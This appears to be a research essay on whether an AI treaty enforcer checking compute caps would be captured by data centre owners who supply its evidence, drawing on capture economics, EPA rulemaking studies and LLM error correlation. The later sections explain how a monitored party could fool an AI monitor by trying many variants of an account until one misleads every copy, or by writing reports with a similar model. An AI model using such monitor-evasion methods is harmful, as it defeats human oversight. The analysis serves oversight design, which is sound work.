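# Would an AI enforcer be captured by the parties that supply its information?

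## What an AI enforcer is and where its information would come from

An AI enforcer is an AI system, or an agency in which AI does most of the work, with the power to detect and stop breaches of a limited set of rules. Nobody has built one. Existing proposals would have it police dangers such as invasions, engineered pandemics, or the training of an AI too powerful for its makers to control. The states and firms it judged would hold much of the information it needed. Scholars of regulation have argued since the 1950s that human agencies in that position tend to come to favour the industries they oversee. Whether an AI would do so too, and whether more or less easily, is an open question that very little writing addresses directly.

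A cap on AI training shows the difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some models already in use took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 by the draft's estimate. People could keep using current models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

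In the draft treaty, a technical body under a US-Chinese council coordinates the checking. Suppose an AI did this instead. The owner of a data centre with several thousand chips reports using them all spring to answer customers' queries with an existing model, which the treaty allows. To check that report, the AI has the owner's job log, readings from meters on the owner's racks, what the owner's staff tell inspectors, and an estimate of the chips' efficiency, which the owner's engineers know best. It may also have satellite pictures or a whistleblower's account, but most of what it can learn about the inside of the building comes through the owner.

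Here, the owner is the monitored party, the state or firm whose compliance the enforcer judges. The principal is whoever gives the enforcer its mandate, such as a legislature or the parties to a treaty. Under a treaty the two roles overlap, because the states that write the mandate are also bound by it.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of enforcement away from its mandate and towards the interests of the regulated. It can happen without bribery when officials hope for jobs in the industry, fear a political fight, or have come to see the industry's problems as the industry sees them. For an AI enforcer, the most important route to capture is information dependence, which is the need for data, expertise or access that the monitored party controls. Economists and lawyers have described regulators that relay a firm's weak evidence, as well as firms that overwhelm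 a regulator with too much evidence.

The idea of regulatory capture is older than the phrase. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), one of the country's earliest national regulators. Olney predicted that as the commission aged, it would grow more inclined to "take the business and railroad view of things". Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, argued that the commission had come to rely on the railroads for political support and was wasting away as a result. Bernstein (1955), in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, described a general life cycle in which a commission starts out vigorous and ends up protecting its industry. The economist George Stigler went further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing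 that industries acquire regulation in the first place and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Stigler's article became the standard reference for capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

Later scholars have been more cautious about claims of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) note that Olney's much-quoted letter records only what one interested observer expected to happen. They think people diagnose capture far too readily, and that a diagnosis should require three things: an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift. They also treat capture as a matter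 of degree. It is weak if the public still does better with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better with no regulation or a complete replacement.

An AI enforcer might come to favour data centre owners without anybody planning it, because the only well-documented account of each data centre is the owner's. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, since they require intent. But the principal's loss is the same either way, so the wider sense of capture, which doesn't require intent, is more useful for an AI enforcer. Their other requirement, that somebody show that enforcement shifted and in which direction, still applies.

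Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two kinds of capture by their results. Mid-century writers worried mostly about regulators that kept new competitors out. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. This is the more likely danger for a cap on training, since the monitored parties mostly want to be left alone.

### Proposals for an AI enforcer

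The usual name for an AI enforcer, "night watchman", comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick popularised the "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 blog post, applies the idea to geopolitics. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The night watchman would stop countries from invading one another, stop large-scale bioterrorism and genocide, and either block or audit any training run that might produce a rival ASI. It would also guard against tampering with itself, premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between states. National governments would still handle ordinary crime.

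The post says little about how the enforcer would observe others. It calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance", says it would be easy to see one country preparing to invade another, and guesses that bioterrorism would be a little harder but manageable. That seems right for armies, which move in the open, but less obviously right for training runs, which happen inside buildings. The post allows that policing training runs might take extensive oversight of the training process. A comment on the post raises the hope of "an impartial judge that is hard to sway" but expresses doubt because powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges. Neither the post nor the comment says where the judge's evidence would come from.

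*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the proposal to other stars. Forethought reasons that nobody can punish a crime in a distant galaxy, so every probe leaving the solar system should carry an ASI, the nightwatchman, to prevent crimes. It would enforce only a few rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would remain stronger than everyone else in its colony and let no probe leave without a nightwatchman aboard.

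Forethought says surveillance would probably have to be "fairly extensive". The nightwatchman would need to detect work on superweapons, launches towards other stars and attempts to disable its monitoring. That probably means auditing how the colony uses its computing power and perhaps watching every large industrial facility. The nightwatchman would also have to be almost perfect, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be well below one. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

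That guarantee covers the enforcer's aims but not its evidence, so an AI that applied its code perfectly could still apply it to biased evidence. How serious this problem is depends on the enforcer's power. A nightwatchman that dominates its colony can put instruments wherever it likes, while an enforcer that rival states set up by treaty has only the instruments those states agree to.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a nearer-term scenario that falls between these cases, recommends how the United States and China might slow the race to superintelligence. As *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it, the two countries would trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, move them into licensed data centres that each side could audit, and together raise a shared limit on AI capability. Around 2040, if researchers had made AI trustworthy by then, governments would give it the final say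 over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while people continued to make policy.

Two similar ideas are easy to confuse with an AI enforcer. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their own AI agents to obey instructions except where obeying would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent restrains the state that deploys it and does not judge other states, though they would still want proof that the deployed agents were built this way. The second idea, AI-assisted regulation, is already in use. Tax offices and financial supervisors use machine learning to pick out suspicious returns or trades, but officials decide what to do about them, so any capture is still capture of the officials.

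### Four kinds of input

The information an enforcer would have about a monitored party can be sorted by who controls the supply. Proposals for verifying AI treaties mostly assume human inspectors, but they give a fair idea of what information would be available to an AI.

Most schemes begin with declarations, which are the monitored party's own statements of what it has or does. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are accurately described and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The monitored party can lie or leave things out, and its declaration can also be unreliable even when the party isn't trying to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of two sites, one in the United Arab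 Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with the companies' announcements and found that they did not match. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties to Plan A, which is advertised as needing no trust, must still trust baseline declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

A data feed is a continuous stream of readings from equipment at the monitored party's site. Baker and colleagues describe chip security features that log the chips' activity, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying compliance with rules on data centres could be possible within a few years, with a serious effort that includes building special-purpose hardware and installing it on site.

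The enforcer's side may design the monitoring device, but the device sits in the owner's building, so both have some control over the feed. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires guards, access controls and inspection, because somebody must make sure that the devices are wired correctly. In that design, confidential data never leaves the facility, and the enforcer receives only the information the parties agreed on beforehand. A feed can fail because someone tampers with it or disguises a workload as innocent. It can also work as designed and still leave out something important, because the monitored party helped decide what it would carry. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them.

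Access and cooperation cover information that an enforcer can get only if the monitored party admits inspectors or answers questions. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would place auditors permanently inside selected high-risk organisations. Other schemes rely on interviews with staff. The monitored party can refuse to cooperate, delay, or coach its employees, and Baker and colleagues say that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices lie. They also note a partial remedy from nuclear inspection, where the inspectorate can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide.

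An AI might need less of the usual access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses an AI that would examine sensitive material and report only a harmless conclusion, so the host would expose fewer secrets by letting it in. The host would still have to let the AI in and give it the files.

Expertise is the knowledge needed to turn evidence into a judgement, and it is the easiest of these inputs to overlook. In an invented example, the meters show 1,000 chips busy for 40 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. Real workloads fall short of the peak. If the chips averaged 40 percent of it, the job used about 1.4 × 10^24 operations and broke the cap, but at 20 percent it used about 0.7 × 10^24 and stayed under. The meters may not show which percentage is right, and the people best placed to know work for the owner. Baker and colleagues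 list estimating this percentage as an open technical problem.

The cap itself raises the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make a model trained with 10^24 operations more capable over time, so the parties may need to revise the threshold. AI developers know most about how fast their own algorithms improve, but even their honest advice can reflect their firms' assumptions.

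Some evidence falls outside these four kinds because the monitored party does not supply it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite sensing, customs records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers among the methods a country can use without another country's permission. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that large computing clusters are bulky and so easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Evidence counts as independent when the monitored party has no practical way to withhold or alter it. However, much of this evidence does not show what happens inside a building. Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it.

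### Capture, deception and blindness

An enforcer with poor information can go wrong in ways that look alike from outside and call for different remedies.

An enforcer is captured when its judgement becomes lastingly biased towards the party it monitors. In the earlier efficiency example, the owner's engineers propose a figure of 20 percent, with good documentation, and the enforcer adopts it as the default for every site. For years afterwards, it clears doubtful cases that it would have sent for inspection had it used a neutral estimate. Each decision has a respectable reason, and the files may contain no false statements.

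Deception gives the enforcer a false belief about one case. For example, an owner trains a forbidden model and forges the job log so that the work looks like customer service, and the enforcer accepts the log. If a whistleblower later produces the real log, the enforcer corrects its belief, and its way of judging other sites may have been sound throughout.

Blindness means that the enforcer has no evidence and knows it. If an owner unplugs the meters and turns the inspectors away for several weeks, the record for those weeks is empty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have faced similar gaps in Iran. Plan A has a standing blind spot because its planners do not expect to trace 1.5 percent of chips. Monitoring equipment does not solve this problem. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for such equipment, objected that a government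 could build data centres the verifier did not know about. The author agreed and called the problem important but out of scope.

More cross-checking helps against deception, and treating refusal as a breach helps against blindness. Capture is harder to fix because it impairs the judgement the enforcer would use to weigh the extra evidence. One failure can also lead to another. If an enforcer has no readings for a site and relies on the owner's account each time because nothing else is on file, its blindness starts to become capture.

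There are three broad positions on whether an AI enforcer would be captured by the parties that supply its information. None has a standard statement, so the case for each draws on work about regulation, arms control and the oversight of AI. The first is that an AI enforcer would be more exposed to capture than a human agency. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI would no longer depend on those parties, because it could check for itself what officials now take on trust. The third is that the risk depends mainly on the rules for collecting evidence, whoever applies them, including what monitored parties must hand over and what happens when they refuse. The disagreement is over whether the enforcer can get evidence that the monitored party does not control, whether a monitored party can steer an AI by choosing what it sees, and whose expertise the enforcer would rely on.

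## How regulators are captured through the information they need

Economists first modelled capture as a kind of bribery. Jean Tirole set out the standard model in 1986 and developed it with Jean-Jacques Laffont in a 1993 book on procurement and regulation. In this model, a principal, such as a government, must set terms for a firm without knowing its costs, so it appoints a regulator to investigate. The regulator may find evidence of those costs and has some choice about whether to report it.

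A regulated firm with low costs can pretend to have high ones and charge accordingly. Economists call what it gains this way its information rent. Evidence of low costs would cut the rent, so the firm will reward the regulator for leaving that evidence out of its reports. The reward is rarely cash. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) mentions future jobs, contracts for the regulator's family or associates, and private information about the firm's plans. The principal that the regulator reports to can respond by rewarding the regulator for what it reports, or by giving it less discretion.

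Agrell and Gautier doubt that bribery explains much regulatory capture in Western countries. Most regulators there are career civil servants with limited discretion, and researchers have found only weak evidence that officials go easy on an industry because they hope to work in it. Yet many rulings favour regulated firms. An AI enforcer would presumably have no use for money or a second career, though the people who maintained it might. If bribes and job prospects were the only routes to capture, an AI would have a large advantage over human officials.

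### Soft capture

A firm can also capture a regulator without paying anyone. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the firm offers the regulator free information that is worse than what the regulator could have produced. The regulator passes it on to save work.

In the model, a firm knows whether its cost per unit is low or high, while a principal knows only the odds. The regulator can spend m on a study that produces a signal, which is a report that the firm's cost is low or high. The report's accuracy can range from right half the time, which makes it worthless, to always right, which fully reveals the firm's cost. The principal can see that a report has arrived but not how accurate it is, so it can pay the regulator only for delivering one. It pays m, just enough to cover the study.

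The firm then supplies a less accurate report of its own, free of charge. The regulator can submit this report as its own work and keep all of m. The firm also gains, because a less accurate report protects more of its rent. Neither side has promised the other anything, so there is no side deal for an investigator to find. Agrell and Gautier call this "a congruence of interests", as opposed to an exchange of favours.

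A numerical example shows what each party gains and loses. Suppose q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the principal, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The firm's cost is either 4 or 5 per unit, with equal odds. The regulator's report is right 80 percent of the time and the firm's report 60 percent.

If the principal knew the firm's cost, it would order 6 units from a low-cost firm or 5 from a high-cost firm, and pay what they cost to make. Since it does not know, it offers two contracts, one for each type of firm. A low-cost firm could take the high-cost contract and make a profit of 1 on every unit. To prevent this, the principal has to let the low-cost firm earn the same total profit under its own contract, so its rent equals the number of units in the high-cost contract. The principal can reduce the rent by making the high-cost contract smaller, but it then loses useful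 output whenever the firm's costs are high.

The principal orders less from a high-cost firm when low costs are more likely. If p is the probability of low costs given the report, the best order is 5 − p/(1 − p). With no report, p is 0.5 and the order is 4. A report indicating low costs raises p to 0.8 and reduces the order to 1, while one indicating high costs lowers p to 0.2 and raises the order to 4.75. A low-cost firm faces the smaller order 80 percent of the time, so its expected rent is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.75, or 1.75.

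If the firm's report replaces the regulator's and the principal does not notice, the principal still orders 1 or 4.75. But the report now exposes a low-cost firm only 60 percent of the time, so the expected rent rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4.75 = 2.5. If the principal knows how weak the report is, it reacts less to it, ordering 3.5 or 4.33, and the expected rent rises to 3.83.

| What the principal acts on | Order after a "low cost" report | Order after a "high cost" report | Low-cost firm's expected rent | Principal's expected gain, before paying the regulator |
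|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's report | 1 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 13.56 |
| The firm's report, mistaken for the regulator's | 1 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 12.39 |
| The firm's report, known to be weak | 3.5 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 13.04 |
| No report | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13.00 |

The low-cost firm earns more when the principal distrusts the report than when the principal believes it, because a distrustful principal has less information to act on and so presses the firm less hard. The principal still gains from knowing that the report is unreliable. While fooled, it does worse than it would with no report, because it makes drastic cuts based on evidence that is wrong 40 percent of the time. Discovering soft capture therefore stops the principal from making confident mistakes, but it does not supply the missing information. An AI enforcer that learned to distrust a data centre owner's figure for chip efficiency would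 still not know whether the owner had broken the cap.

In the older bribery model, with the same numbers, a firm that the regulator had found to be low-cost would pay up to 3 to suppress the finding, provided the principal took silence to mean that the regulator had found nothing. The 3 is the difference between a rent of 4 and a rent of 1. In soft capture, the firm gets part of this benefit without paying for it.

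Agrell and Gautier give the principal three ways to respond. The first is to do without the regulator and rely on what it already knows. The second is to accept the firm's report and discount it. The principal must still pay the regulator m, because the firm volunteers a report only to head off a better one and would send nothing if nobody could carry out an independent study. In the example, a correctly discounted report is worth 0.04 to the principal, so this option makes sense only if m is less than 0.04.

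The remaining option is to reward the regulator when the firm's final contract matches the one a good report would have led to. This costs more than m, because the reward must outweigh the bribe that the firm now has a reason to offer. The reward must also be large if the two reports are close in accuracy, because the regulator's extra effort then makes little difference to the result. Halving the gap in accuracy doubles the part of the reward that covers the effort. A sensible principal may therefore accept soft capture when the firm's report is fairly good and the regulator's would be only slightly better.

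Even then, the regulator's ability to do its own study matters, because a firm that wants to forestall a better study has to offer a better report. An agency that seldom does its own analysis can still get more honest information if firms can see that it is able to.

The model covers setting terms for a firm, not catching breaches. It also assumes that the principal hears only from the regulator and that inaccurate reports carry no penalty. A whistleblower, a rival's evidence or a penalty for false reports would all make soft capture harder. Cheap AI analysis might reduce m, but some temptation remains as long as m is above zero and the principal cannot judge quality.

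Agrell and Gautier give a real example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It took many of its standards from trade and professional associations. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, OSHA relied on industry consultants, who estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion. A 1995 report to Congress put the actual cost at $228 million to $278 million. The report documented similar overestimates for rules on cotton dust, lead, ethylene oxide and formaldehyde.

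These figures show that OSHA depended on industry's numbers and that the numbers were far too high. They are weaker evidence of capture, because OSHA issued the vinyl chloride rule despite the estimate, and even an honest forecast can be too high if firms find cheaper methods once they have to comply. Showing capture would require evidence that inflated estimates led OSHA to choose weaker rules, and Agrell and Gautier do not show that this happened. They also see signs that industry's estimates became more accurate over time.

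Their Swedish case shows more directly how an industry's draft can become the official rule. The Swedish government asked its electricity regulator, which oversaw 180 distributors, to set standards for quality of service. In 2001 the regulator instead endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry's association, under which distributors compensated customers for power cuts. Parliament later pressed again for independent rules. The regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure and compensation amounts of the industry's scheme. Those amounts may have been fair, but everybody else had to argue from figures the industry had chosen.

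Timing can have the same effect. European law made a new energy agency responsible for a common technical code for electricity grids. The grid operators' organisation started work in July 2009, while the agency was not due to open until March 2011, and in practice the operators wrote the code. A treaty body would be in a similar position if data centre owners agreed on a method for estimating chip efficiency before the body hired its first engineer. Some regulators hand over even more. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft.

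### Information capture

A regulator can also lose control because it receives too much information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses "information capture" to mean gaining control of a regulatory decision through excessive, costly information. The paper examines the usual American rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments from the public, and then issues a final rule.

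The law requires the agency to "consider" the comments, which in practice means answering every significant one. If the agency misses something important, a court may send the rule back. In 1977 a federal appeals court overturned a Food and Drug Administration rule on whitefish partly because the agency had left a technical comment unanswered. Companies that may want to sue later therefore have good reason to put every possible objection into their comments, in detail. Their comments can be any length, and the agency has to read them. Courts protect themselves from overlong filings by limiting the length of briefs and even setting rules for margins and font size.

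An extra page of comments takes the sender little effort, but the agency has to read it and may lose in court if it doesn't respond. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically writes more than a hundred pages of responses even for a minor rule. For one major rule, it wrote thousands of pages after receiving more than 100,000 comments. Agencies also defend themselves by making their own rules longer and more technical, so that outsiders find them harder to follow.

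Public interest groups that oppose the industry could help the agency by sorting through the material in its file and pointing out what is wrong or irrelevant, but some drop out as the file grows, occasionally halfway through. These groups live largely on donations, and donors respond more readily to dangers they can picture than to technical details. A larger file makes taking part more expensive and gives a group less to show its donors. When groups drop out, the agency hears from only one well-informed side, which is also the side most likely to sue.

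Information capture does not require bad faith. A company may send an agency a thousand pages simply to protect its right to go to court, and diligent officials may read them all, but the rule can still favour the company if nobody else asked for corrections. Wagner argues that information capture, unlike bribery and soft capture, can overcome officials who are determined to resist it. Some companies flood agencies with information on purpose, to exhaust their opponents, but under the current procedure flooding helps them whatever their motive. Wagner's remedies therefore concentrate on the procedure, and include filters on what participants may submit. A treaty could easily recreate the problem, since any state accused of breaking the cap would want the enforcer to respond to every explanation it offered.

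Steven Croley, another legal scholar, finds little support for the idea that industries control agencies in this way. He argues that if one group gives an agency biased information, groups with opposing interests can challenge it. His argument is persuasive only if the opposing groups take part, and Wagner later counted how often they did.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from industry, nearly all of its rules for major sources of such pollution. The EPA was a demanding test case because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and other familiar means of capture. Law students used the index of each rule's public file to record who had contacted the agency, when, and how. They also read the EPA's account of the significant comments on each proposal and noted whether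 the resulting changes weakened or strengthened the rule.

Most of the contact took place before the EPA published its proposals for public comment. During that time, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, plus 86 more connected with formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine informal contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. (Wagner and colleagues say that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, but their averages give a ratio of 120.) After publication, industry supplied 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups on fewer than half.

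After reading the comments, the EPA made about 13 significant changes to the average rule, and 83 percent of those changes weakened the rule. Rules that drew more comments from industry also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The EPA asked for much of this contact because it had to work out how far each kind of plant could cut its emissions, and the companies that ran the plants knew most about that. In interviews for a doctoral dissertation, one EPA official told Cary Coglianese that the agency brought companies in early because the alternative was to write rules from textbooks when "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft rule and submitting it before the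 agency had started its own work. That is closer to soft capture than to flooding. There were also only about 40 comments per rule, though some may have been very long. The study is therefore better evidence that the EPA depended on industry than that industry overwhelmed it.

The EPA issued 73 percent of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, and public interest groups had probably brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those orders. Wagner and colleagues suggest that these lawsuits may have backfired, because an agency in a hurry has less time to look beyond what industry tells it.

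The study leaves little doubt that industry dominated the contacts, but the effect on the rules is less certain. The students' coding was unreliable for some of the changes, especially those that favoured public interest groups, and did not distinguish large changes from small ones. Some changes that weakened the rules may have corrected mistakes about how a plant worked. The EPA may also have made its proposals stricter than necessary because it expected to make concessions. Wagner and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because courts review each objection separately and give an agency no credit for a fair compromise overall. But they acknowledge that they cannot show how much the imbalance affected the substance of the rules.

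### Influence that brings information with it

Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* gives a reason to hesitate before trying to prevent capture by appointing a regulator whom firms cannot influence. In Tai's model, a captured regulator comes to want more of what the industry wants. The industry can bring about this change in preferences through two kinds of effort. One only wins the regulator over, while the other also produces information that makes the effects of a policy less uncertain. For instance, a bank might pay for a careful study of how a proposed rule would affect lending, partly in the hope that discussing it at length will bring its supervisor round to the bank's view.

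If the supervisor's preferences could never change, the bank would have less reason to pay for the study. Tai concludes that the principal does better with an official who starts out more opposed to the industry than the principal is, and whom the industry can win over by means that also produce useful information. Such an official is generally preferable to one who shares the principal's preferences and cannot be influenced. The official's initial opposition leaves room for some movement towards the industry.

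This is awkward for proposals such as Forethought's nightwatchman, whose fixed commitment to a narrow code is much of its appeal. A data centre owner with no hope of changing the enforcer's outlook might stop paying for careful measurements of chip efficiency. But firms can have other reasons to provide information. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the firm does so because it fears that the regulator will otherwise produce better information itself. An enforcer with fixed preferences could still use that fear, or demand the measurements and treat refusal as a breach. The loss Tai describes would be greatest where neither method works, most obviously for knowledge the enforcer does not know to ask for. Tai supports the model with examples from financial regulation, but the size of the loss in practice is still unknown.

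### How much proof a claim of capture needs

A sceptic could accept that all these mechanisms are possible but doubt that they explain much. Carpenter and Moss trace the readiness to see capture everywhere partly to Stigler, who held that scholars should infer a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who uses this method will find a winner.

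For example, once the large textile firms had complied with OSHA's limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule because the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it. They compare Viscusi's reasoning to convicting a son of murder because witnesses saw him quarrelling with his father a few days earlier. The quarrel is a good reason to investigate the son, but it doesn't prove that he committed the murder.

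Carpenter and Moss therefore set a three-part standard for diagnosing capture, which requires a testable account of the public interest, a shift away from it, and deliberate action by the industry. Few cases meet it. They think the closest in the United States is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now abolished agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but they consider false accusations the more common error, and a harmful one, because people who diagnose capture often recommend abolishing the regulation.

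The air pollution rules come fairly close to meeting this standard. The Clean Air Act gives a testable definition of the public interest, because it requires existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent. The public files contain ample evidence that industry acted deliberately, but good evidence of a shift is missing. The count of weakening changes measures how far each rule moved from the EPA's own proposal, which may have been stricter or looser than the law required. Court judgments are more informative, and environmental groups won five of the six cases that judges decided. But those six rules may not be typical of the other 84, because groups tend to sue where they expect to win.

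*The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro 2012) proposes presuming capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies its industry favours. The agency or the industry would then have to show that those policies were the best available under the agency's mandate. Shapiro argues that most protective laws ask for as much protection as is reasonable, while the industry usually wants as little as possible, so constant agreement between agency and industry is suspicious. This test can also catch capture among well-meaning officials, whom an industry may sway by dominating the information they receive. Its weakness is that the industry is sometimes right, and may often be right about facts it knows better than anyone else.

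How much proof of capture the principal needs depends on what it plans to do with the answer. Before abolishing an agency or replacing an AI enforcer, it should want something like the proof that Carpenter and Moss demand. Shapiro's presumption is enough to justify a closer look. If an AI enforcer kept clearing doubtful cases because it had adopted the data centre owners' 20 percent figure for chip efficiency, as in the earlier example, that would be a good reason to measure efficiency independently at a sample of sites. If the true figure turned out to be 40 percent, the principal would know that enforcement had been too lenient, but it would still have to find out whether the owners had pushed for the lower figure on purpose or their engineers had been wrong.

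Each route to capture depends on a different trait of the regulator, and an AI enforcer might have some of these traits without the others.

| Route to capture | What the regulated firm does | What it needs from the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for silence | Offers money, contracts or a later job in return for hiding evidence | A wish for money |
| Soft capture | Supplies a free report that is weaker than the regulator's own would be | A wish to save effort |
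| Information capture | Sends more material than the regulator can properly examine, on purpose or not | Limited attention |
| Change of preferences | Wins the regulator over, sometimes while also supplying useful information | Changeable preferences |

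## The case that an AI enforcer would be more exposed than a human agency

The simplest argument for this position is that an enforcer depends on whoever holds the evidence, whether the enforcer is a human official or software. Even an AI that wanted neither money nor easier work would have to judge a data centre largely by what the owner let it see.

Air pollution monitors are a useful comparison because they are machines and can't take bribes. In the United States, state and local agencies run many of the monitors, and their governments must draw up a clean-up plan, often a costly one, if the readings are too high. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to stop recording when local governments forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300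 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Those monitors may have been accurate whenever they were on, but the people who could switch them off still had some control over what was recorded.

In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022), the legal scholars Cuéllar and Huq argue that building a rule into an AI leaves officials less room to slack off or favour an industry. They add that the risk of capture returns if lawmakers cannot trust the people who design the AI or supply its training data. Those people might even work for the monitored firms.

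The arguments so far suggest that an AI enforcer would be about as dependent as a human agency. There are four other arguments that it would be more exposed: its copies would share errors, monitored parties could learn its decision rule, biased reports could shift its idea of what is normal, and it might overlook breaches to keep its data coming.

### Shared errors across copies

Suppose a data centre owner's account of its work would mislead 10 percent of human inspectors, who differ in training and temperament. An owner with 100 sites, each with its own inspector, can expect about ten inspectors to accept the account. Now suppose copies of one model inspect the sites instead, and the account has a 10 percent chance of misleading the model. The expected number of errors is still ten, but either all 100 copies accept the account or none does.

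This matters more if the owner can try again. If each variation of the account independently has a 10 percent chance of misleading the model, the chance that at least one of 44 variations works is 1 − 0.9^44, or about 99 percent, and that variation then works on every copy. A variation that has misled one human inspector would still mislead only about 10 percent of the others.

The example assumes that the owner can see which variations work and that failures have no consequences. If half of all failures led to an investigation that stopped further attempts, the owner would have only an 18 percent chance of succeeding before the first investigation, however many variations it had prepared. The argument is therefore strongest where a rejected explanation has no consequences, as when an owner can submit a revised one.

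Real copies do not always agree, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model bet against each other on questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, using the formula N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation. Using forty copies hardly raised that number. If the same correlation held in the inspection example, an account that had misled one copy would mislead another 73 percent of the time.

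Using different models would only partly solve this problem. When Begin and colleagues compared models from four families, the correlation fell to 0.40. Suppose an enforcer cleared a site only if two different models both accepted the owner's account. If the models' errors were independent, an owner who tried 44 variations would have a 36 percent chance of getting both models to accept at least one. With a correlation of 0.40, the chance would be 87 percent. Requiring agreement would also produce more false alarms, since either model could block an honest owner.

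More capable models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. An owner might therefore get a more favorable judgment by writing its reports with a model similar to the enforcer's.

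None of this shows that copies of a model would share more errors than the staff of one agency, who work from the same handbook and learn from the same senior colleagues. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on what they are compared with and which models and questions are chosen. Here the right comparison is with human inspectors judging the same evidence. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's, but judging a data centre's records is a different task.

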